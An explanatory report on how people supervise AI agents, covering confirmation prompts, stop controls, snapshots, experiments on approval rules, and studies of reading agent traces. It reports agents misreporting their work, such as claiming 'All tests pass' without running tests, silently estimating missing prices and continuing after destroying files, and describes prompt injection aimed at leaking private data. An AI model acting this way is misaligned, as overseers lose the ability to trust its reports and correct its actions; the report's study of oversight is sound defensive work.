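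These numbers are good, but the control is still closer to an instruction than a limit, because the model was trained to request confirmation but also determined when it was needed. The card gives no figure for needless confirmations, which can cause approval fatigue. It also measures only whether the model requested confirmation, not whether the user then caught the mistake. The experiment with hired testers on Claude Code gives little reason for optimism that users would.

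OpenAI trained the model to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, rather than ask the user to confirm them. In tests the model refused 89% of these tasks, while one version of Operator had refused 98%.

Forced supervision was a backstop for when the model failed to check with the user. When the agent entered a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account, the software switched on "watch mode" for the rest of the task. It paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Because the software enforced the pause, it would have worked even if the model had lost an instruction. If Yue's agent had worked this way, it would have paused soon after she put down her phone.

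Watch mode can confirm that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention. Bainbridge's doubts about watching an uneventful display apply fully here. Watch mode also removes most of the benefit of delegating, since a user who has to watch an agent sort her email might as well sort it herself. It makes more sense for five minutes on a bank's website than for an afternoon of filing.

Takeover let users enter a password without showing it to the agent, which normally worked from screenshots of its browser. At a login page, the agent paused and asked the user to take control, and the system captured no screenshots while she typed. Users could also take over to do a difficult step by hand. Handing control back was less reliable because the task's state had changed, and OpenAI warned that the agent sometimes had to restart the run or ask for another takeover.

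### How OpenAI's current browser agent handles the same decisions

ChatGPT Work's default setting, "Always ask", requires the agent to get the user's agreement before it uses a website, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sharing personal information, buying things and deleting among the actions that need a further confirmation.

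Sign-in has changed more. An earlier version of the cloud browser, OpenAI's remote browser for ChatGPT Work, did not accept credentials or complete payments, so tasks that needed either stopped. Users can now sign in through a form that passes the password directly to the browser without showing it to the model. A separate review model first checks the request for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords. The agent can now do more, but users' safety depends more on the review model and their own answers.

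Since October the agent has also been able to work in the user's own browser. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files in open Chrome tabs, whereas the ordinary chat mode can only read them. People are usually already signed in to the sites they have open, so the agent may never reach a login page and the pause that came with it. The interface then has to rely more on confirmation.

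### Stopping an agent, and trying a job out first

A stop control is for mistakes that got past every earlier control. Yue's experience suggests that the software has to act on a stop command before the model does, and that the command has to work from whatever device the user is holding. People could interrupt ChatGPT agent from a phone, a website or a desktop app. This was easier to arrange because the work ran on OpenAI's computers rather than on a machine in another room.

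OpenClaw's list of stop phrases partly meets both requirements. It works from the messaging app and now covers Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and several other languages. But the whole message has to match a phrase on the list, presumably so that "stop sending me that newsletter" doesn't shut the agent down. The new list clearly catches two of Yue's three orders, "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the published examples, and strict matching may well miss it. A button would avoid the problem because users wouldn't have to remember the right phrase in a panic.

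Stopping an agent limits the damage from a loop that works through an inbox for several minutes, but does little about a single command that wipes a database in a second. The user needs to see what such a command will do before it runs.

Drafts and dry runs let a user who can't read the agent's commands judge their results instead. With a draft, the agent writes the email and the user sends it. In a dry run, the agent or its software lists what it would delete, or makes the change on a copy, as Replit does with its temporary copy of a live app. Both help when the agent has misunderstood the job.

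Yue had in effect asked for a dry run too, since she wanted suggestions first. But the agent already had permission to delete messages, and her instruction was the only safeguard. It would be safer to give the agent read-only access while it draws up the list, then permission to delete only the listed messages.

Her weeks with the test inbox were another kind of trial, and they misled her. She wrote that she "got overconfident" because the routine had worked for so long. She could learn from the trial whether the agent picked sensible emails to delete, but not whether it had a fault that appeared only when the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. This is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity, because she extended trust built under one set of circumstances to another.

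### What 290 reports of damaged files add

The analysis of 290 reports gives some idea of how often these controls fail, and how. The reports are public complaints and security findings about 13 coding tools, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI model label the reports and reviewed its labels.

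Failures of user review, where prompts were skipped or uninformative, contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). Faults in the product's own safeguards contributed to 218. The sample cannot show how often agents cause damage, because people don't report the sessions that go well. It may also understate the users' role, since people complaining about a product have little reason to mention that they approved the command.

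The researchers also classified what happened in 207 reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack. About 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Where the reports described how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, so users usually can't rely on an agent to report its own mistake. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

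That last figure is the best argument for snapshots (saved copies of an earlier state). More than four-fifths of the cases are overwrites or deletions, which can in principle be reversed if a copy of the old version exists.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a system, YoloFS, that does this for a whole computer. It puts the agent's changes in a holding area, but shows the agent the files as if they had already changed. After each command, the system takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command actually affected, so the agent can go back and try another way. The agent cannot commit its own work. At the end, the user sees the overall changes and either commits or discards them.

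In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but it stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without the system, and needed fewer answers from the user. A person still has to read the final list carefully. Making one decision about visible effects instead of many about commands should help, though users may skim a long list too.

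### When undo can replace approval

Undo can replace prior approval when the old state is stored where the agent can't reach it. Programmers often rely on Git, a system that records successive versions of a project, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. It also doesn't track anything outside the project, where 42% of the harm in the reports occurred.

The user must also notice the damage while the copy still exists. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, later in 10% and never in 8%. Replit permanently erases a removed production database after seven days, so someone who checks their app once a month may notice too late to recover it.

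Restoring old data can erase newer data. Returning a shop's database to its state at noon also deletes the orders that arrived at one o'clock. An undo button may also restore less than people expect. Replit's ordinary rollback doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option, and even then it restores only the development copy. Restoring live data requires a separate procedure.

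An inbox meets these conditions fairly well. An agent that can move messages to a holding folder, but cannot empty it, could reasonably sort thousands of emails without asking about each one. The user would look through the folder later and lose little if the agent had misfiled something.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment, because their effects reach beyond the system that holds the snapshot. Deleting an email from the sender's outbox doesn't make the recipient forget it. A payment may be refundable, but that depends on the seller's terms and goodwill. Designers can delay these effects, for instance by holding outgoing mail for a few minutes so that users can undo sending as they would a change to a file. A check can only prevent a mistake if it happens before the delay ends.

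Disclosure is the hardest case because the harmful step can be as inconspicuous as reading a file. A user can change a leaked password, but she can't retrieve a medical record that a stranger has copied. YoloFS therefore lets the agent change files freely in the holding area, but asks the user before the agent can read sensitive locations.

An attacker may also try to cause the disclosure through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent with attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, the model resisted 67% of them without help from the product's other defences. Snapshots would not have helped with the remaining third. It is better to give the agent access only to the data its task needs, and to ask the user before anything private is sent.

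## An experiment on letting ordinary users set an agent's rules in advance

Many programmers who write standing rules for Claude Code make them so broad that they allow almost any command. Yan tested whether people who don't write software would do better with rules about consequences, such as whether an agent may spend money. The idea is attractive because people who can't judge a shell command still know what they want done with their money. Such a rule is also enforced, unlike the instruction that Yue's agent apparently lost.

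In the experiment, however, people who set their own rules let through more overreach than people who answered a prompt for every action.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

In August 2026 Yan recruited American adults through a user-testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising the simulated day of email and travel, with its 11 required actions and 7 overreaching ones.

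Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", but Yan varied who made the decision. One group of 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing 8 and passing the other 10 to the user. Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, the model could not block anything.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

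### One participant's day

A hypothetical participant chooses "ask" for spending, sending and deleting, and "never" for private information. At each prompt, she does what most people in her group did.

In the morning the agent searches her inbox for the trip confirmations and updates her calendar without asking. It asks before trashing a promotional email and before replying to a dinner invitation, and she agrees to both. Then it asks to call the airport to confirm her flight. The task doesn't require the call, but it sounds helpful, and all 31 people in her group who saw the prompt approved it.

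In the afternoon she approves a $35 ride to the airport and a message to her roommate, both of which the task requires. She also approves the travel insurance, as 19 of 31 people did, and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, as 17 of 29 did. Her "never" rule stops the agent from reading her bank transactions.

In the evening she approves a meeting invitation to a colleague and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary. She refuses a public post about her travels, as a narrow majority did, but approves a $25 lounge pass. Her rule also stops the agent from reading her private messages.

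She answered 11 prompts, and four of the seven overreaching actions went through. The real group averaged 10.9 prompts and 4.2 such actions. Her one "never" rule blocked two actions without stopping anything she wanted. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the insurance and the lounge pass, but also her ride to the airport.

### Why the rules gave less protection

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
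|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went through under every design.

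The rules cut the number of prompts, but writing them took time. After adjustment, they saved about 13 seconds compared with per-action approval, though plausible values range from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. Yan expects the saving to grow in longer use, since people set the rules only once.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent acts. Only 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, 199 of this group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts. Users approved 133 of them, which accounts for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The "allow" rules let through the other 15.

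If this group had refused prompts as often as the per-action group did, those refusals and the "never" rules would together have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did. So the rules themselves did little harm, and the shortfall came from how people answered the remaining prompts.

It isn't clear from Yan's data why they approved so many. The people who objected most to an action may already have banned it, which would leave more permissive people answering the prompts. But the group also did worse overall, even with the banned actions counted as blocked, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger.

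The comparison also has a design weakness, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited 19 more for the standing-rules group alone. Without those 19, the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points, so they don't seem to have caused it. But excluding them leaves only 16 people in the standing-rules group.

Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of insurance she didn't ask for. But participants had said beforehand how they would want an agent to behave in similar situations. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned something the participant had said the agent should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. This group also reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference from the other groups.

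"Ask" is a reasonable choice when a category mixes wanted and unwanted actions, as spending did. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient or the amount. A rule that allowed spending only on transport, up to $40, would have permitted the ride and blocked both extras. Yan also suggests that software could propose such a rule after repeated approvals and let the user confirm it. Confirmation is important because repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

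The automated reviewer did better than its group's 53.9%. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but its users then approved almost half of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three required actions, including the ride.

### Why people caught more here than in Claude Code

People asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, whereas the testers in the Claude Code experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The difference is odd, because those commands were clearly dangerous and several of Yan's overreaching actions were arguably useful.

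Yan's sessions were short, which left less time for approval fatigue. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would have narrowed the 46-point gap by only three or four points.

Plain language is a more promising explanation, since "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. But people can catch most bad requests in technical language too. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught 66% of the threats, and players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands. Many players were probably programmers, since the game drew attention on a technology forum.

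Wording still mattered in the game. Players missed 52.5% of the attacks that used a familiar script name, compared with 28.4% of other attacks of the same general kind, even though a log above the prompt showed what the script contained. They also blocked many safe commands. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Yan's per-action group denied only about 6% of the required actions, so plain descriptions may help at least as much by preventing needless refusals.

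Bad requests were frequent in both the game and Yan's experiment. They made up about 34% of the commands in the game and 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

### What happens when the thing to catch is rare

Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target among distractors, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

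People may miss rare targets because they can't tell them from distractors, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these causes by measuring the ability to tell targets from distractors as z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad actions with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. If she starts demanding more evidence, and her false-alarm rate drops to 1% while her score stays the same, she catches only 42% of bad actions.

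Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern when targets become rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Willingness fell by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though this may be an overestimate because smaller studies reported larger effects.

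People often miss rare targets even when they know how rare they are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells and knew what share of the images contained them. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous images. The problem also affects experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test cases, half of them cancers, to a hospital's breast-screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of those cancers than when they searched for the same ones in a session where cancer was common.

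Boredom may be part of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. That would make the effect closely related to approval fatigue.

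Feedback also affects how people respond to rarity. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets. An agent's user probably gets misleading feedback, because almost every approval appears to turn out fine.

One remedy is to make targets seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 test images, each with a known target, into 250 ordinary ones. People then caught more of the real targets. Airport security does something similar by projecting fake weapons into images of luggage. A coding agent could show an occasional fake request that never runs. But the benefit in the experiments depended on the fakes closely resembling the real targets,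 and people who approve agents' actions face many kinds of danger. Fake requests would also add to the interruptions. Making people wait before they answer has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect.

Rarity probably explains a good part of the gap between Yan's participants and the Claude Code testers, but not all of it, since none of these search experiments produced a miss rate near the testers' 86%. The instructions also differed between studies. Yan's participants only had to decide on requests, and Wauters warned players about threats. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work, and nobody had told them what the study measured.

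One of Yan's results also counts against a simple explanation from rarity. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the per-action group and 70% in the automated-review group, yet the second group refused no more of it. Rarity may matter mostly when bad requests are far scarcer than this. Testing that would require varying their frequency while keeping the wording and instructions the same.

### Showing the consequence of a whole workflow

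Users cannot always judge an action from a plain description of it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

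Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen for such cases. Separate software records what the agent does and tracks which files it built from which data. The screen brings together the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect, which in this case is that the attachment contains material from the raw invoices. Users can open the recorded events behind that statement. They judge for themselves whether the action is a violation, because the screen doesn't label it as one.

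Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the screen, 20 people to each. Every participant judged 12 requests, of which half were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
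| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fairest test of the new design is against the full log, which contained the same facts in time order. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the new screen, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The new screen also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, of which people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

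Yan's per-action group spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so spending 33 seconds on every email would be hard to justify. It makes more sense for a few actions that can't be undone, such as sending financial records to someone outside the company. The design also repeats the user's request in the prompt, which would suit Yan's simpler cases too. A prompt for the lounge pass would then make it obvious that the user hadn't asked for one.

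Hossain and colleagues also tested the tracking software without a human reviewer, letting it block actions that it judged to be violations or couldn't assess. In 120 malicious runs with one agent, the number in which something unsafe happened fell from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. But this depended on a complete record of the agent's actions. With parts missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of the legitimate runs.

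The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence. Real tracking software would sometimes miss a consequence, and a confidently worded but incomplete statement could produce the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent. Half the requests were malicious, so the study doesn't show how people would use the screen when such requests are rare. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments on both problems.

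Nobody in either experiment could lose real money or expose real messages. This may have made participants careless, or knowing they were being studied may have made them more careful than usual. Yan's participants also set their rules for a single simulated day that lasted 11 minutes. Over longer use, a "never" rule will eventually block something its owner wants, and the owner may then narrow the rule or switch it off.

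## Microsoft's studies of reading the record of an agent's steps

Permission prompts and standing rules apply before an agent acts. Someone who leaves an agent working and comes back an hour later has to decide whether the finished result is right. Most products offer a trace for this, a record of the agent's plan, steps and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft Research that tested whether people can find an agent's errors by reading its trace. Participants often could not, and a redesigned trace left them more confident about the errors they missed.

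### The Magentic-UI screen

The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's experimental agent for web browsing, coding and handling files. The user types a task, and the agent proposes a step-by-step plan. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the user can change this plan in an editor or through written feedback before the agent does anything. Someone buying museum tickets could tell it to use the museums' own websites instead of resellers. Editing the plan helps with mistakes the user can foresee, but it does little about problems that appear only when the agent reaches the website, such as a missing price.

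As the agent works, the screen lists its actions under each step of the plan, with short descriptions. The user can collapse a step to read a summary of its actions. A second panel has a series of screenshots and a live view of the agent's browser, which the user can take over. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, so the user can compare the description with the page. At the end, the agent gives its answer and a summary of how it got there.

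The screenshots are separate evidence because they record what was on the page. The agent writes the plan, the descriptions, the summaries and the final answer, so the same mistake can appear in all of them.

### The aquarium tickets

The first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents but had not used the one in the study. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

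Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong at the end. These figures reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent, so they don't measure how often people caught the agent's errors. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

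The only wrong pizza order happened because a participant trusted the agent's account. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and read in the log that all three items were in the cart, but it contained only two. Another participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

The aquarium task shows how a wrong number can go unnoticed in a sensible process. Suppose, using invented prices, that a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $28 for the five-year-old, that the two-year-old gets in free, and that annual passes for the family cost $250. Four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 28) = $432, so the passes save $182. The agent finds every price except the five-year-old's, so it fills in $20. It calculates 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = $400 and reports a saving of $150.

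A summary of the agent's steps would be that it looked up the ticket prices, looked up the pass prices, multiplied by four and subtracted. A careful person would have done the same. The error happened inside the first step and doesn't appear in the summary, so a reader who checks the method and the arithmetic will find both correct.

Participants in the later studies reasoned similarly. One accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, which are easy to verify. Those who did often missed errors elsewhere in the process.

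### Too much detail and too little

Agents' summaries leave out most of the agents' actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from thousands of real coding sessions with the logs. The typical session had 59 actions, while the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. But some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

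Also, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. This is a problem for anyone who judges a result by whether the process sounds reasonable, because the plan usually sounds reasonable. The data come only from coding agents, and an AI model did part of the matching between claims and actions. The researchers checked the model by hand and found that its errors favoured the agents, so the true share of actions covered by the reports may be lower.

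Showing users the full trace does not solve the problem either. Participants in Microsoft's first study called it verbose and repetitive, and one said it was "hard for me to go back" after missing a point. However, the trace often contains evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained something, before the failure, that contradicted the error, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

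AI reviewers can also miss evidence when it is spread out. In a test described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), three AI auditors had the full trace of a research project, but all three missed that the final report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across the records of several experiments, with nothing to connect them.

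The second Microsoft study therefore tried three shorter overviews, each linked to highlighted screenshots. The first was a flowchart that showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The second, the citation design, was a paragraph justifying the answer, in which clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshot. The third was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests.

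Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three.

| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

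People recognised the fewest errors with the flowchart, the design that most emphasises the process. But each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart's errors may have been the hardest to recognise. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

The checklist also had drawbacks. Participants took longest with it and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the context was "very torn apart". Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last for preference but first for checking an answer, so they seem to have understood that they needed the detail they disliked reading.

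### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this screen and four with a copy of the original. Half of the runs had ended in a wrong answer. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

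| | Original trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Both came from people rejecting fewer correct answers, while the number of errors they caught stayed the same.

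The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful sign that they should check again. With the new screen that difference disappeared, which is a failure of trust calibration.

The checklist's green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent wrote that it had found the child's ticket price, that requirement got a tick. One participant said that with the tick the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". An automated version could compare each requirement with the screenshots, but it would make mistakes of its own.

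The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale. For two separate groups of answers, g is the difference between the averages divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation, then multiplied by 1 − 3/(4*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of observations minus two. The multiplication corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch an error, the difference is −41 seconds and the pooled standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

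| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Twelve people are too few to establish any of these effects. The interval for the change in time to catch errors includes zero, so the new screen may not have made people faster. The interval for accuracy is compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. That rise is based on 11 missed errors with each screen, possibly on different tasks. It is also the largest of several differences, one of which could easily stand out by chance.

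Small studies are much better at discovering problems than at measuring them. If a design flaw trips up a quarter of users, a study of 12 people has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Participants themselves said that a reasonable-looking process can mislead people, which is good reason to believe it, but how often this happens is much less certain.

The setting also differed from ordinary use. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two screens. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Half of the answers were wrong, but a better agent would make fewer errors, and these would be easier to miss if the research on rare targets applies here.

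### When the right answer changes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counted as an error. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the maximum and another only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and so didn't qualify for the residents' discount, which only two participants noticed. At a children's museum in the same city, it assumed that the family did live in the state. The agent took the easier path in each case, since the aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, while the museum listed all its prices on one page.

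People also changed their goals when they saw results. Some added dishes to their order after the menu appeared, and one started comparing restaurants when the chosen restaurant's website failed. Another participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

A plan the user approves at the start cannot include preferences she forms halfway through. Asking her about every small choice would bring back the interruptions of permission prompts. Listing the assumptions at the end is a reasonable compromise, and participants liked it. But several wanted to edit an assumption and have the agent redo only the work that depended on it, which the study's interface could not do. The study's accuracy figures cover only questions with a fixed answer, so they do not measure how well the interface helps someone decide what she wants.

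### Later designs and what they measured

Several teams have since published other ways to present a trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) released a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and files, and shows how long each part of the work took. Eight people used it to answer questions about finished runs. They took 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, partly because one person scored only 50% with the older tool.

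Participants answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it produced, and had guidance on where to look. A supervisor checking for errors has no guidance on which step to doubt. AgentGUI made information easier to find, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice a mistake.

Vibe-GUIDE, from September, draws a software project as a graph of its main functions and highlights the parts that a coding agent has just changed. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers the graph and another eight only a chat window. On a test of how well they understood what they had built, the graph group's median score was 6.0 out of 16 and the chat group's was 5.5. The graph group earned more of its points for knowing how parts of the project fitted together, and the chat group for knowing where particular code was. The chat group slowed down by a median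 of 4.5 minutes on the later tasks, while the graph group kept its pace.

Every attempt passed the tests supplied with the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the graph helps people catch a bad change. Developers with the graph trusted the agent slightly less, but all eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

Evidence-linked reports are meant to direct the user's attention to the decisions that matter. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe software that divides an agent's record into pieces, keeps the source of each one, and groups each request with the actions and responses that followed. An AI monitor reads the result and flags decisions for the user to verify, with the evidence attached.

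The October paper tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only what came before the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, up from 55%. None of the eight models did better. In five other cases, Codex disclosed problems that it had not disclosed without the software. In one, a check of an outside service had passed only because the agent reused a saved response. This is evidence that AI monitors can find errors somewhat better, but no experiment tested whether people then make better decisions.

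Also in October, *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented a tree showing what a research agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work less demanding than with an ordinary chat window. Given the results of Microsoft's third study, however, a feeling of understanding is weak evidence that people would catch more errors.

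One design did clearly improve error detection. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns a finished trace into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open a step to see its input and output data. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged finished runs with and without the diagram. They recognised the error in 7 of 23 sessions without it (30%) and in 15 of 23 with it (65%).

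| Error in the run | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated an invented place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

This seems to contradict Microsoft's poor result for flowcharts, but the kinds of error involved probably explain much of the difference. A missing sheet appears in the diagram as a missing branch. The diagram helped least with errors such as an invented place name or an estimated ticket price, which would leave it looking correct.

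Participants who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so prompting everyone to do it might help less than these figures suggest.

The 65% is hard to interpret because every run contained an error, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. The diagram may have made people better at telling good work from bad, or it may only have made them more suspicious.

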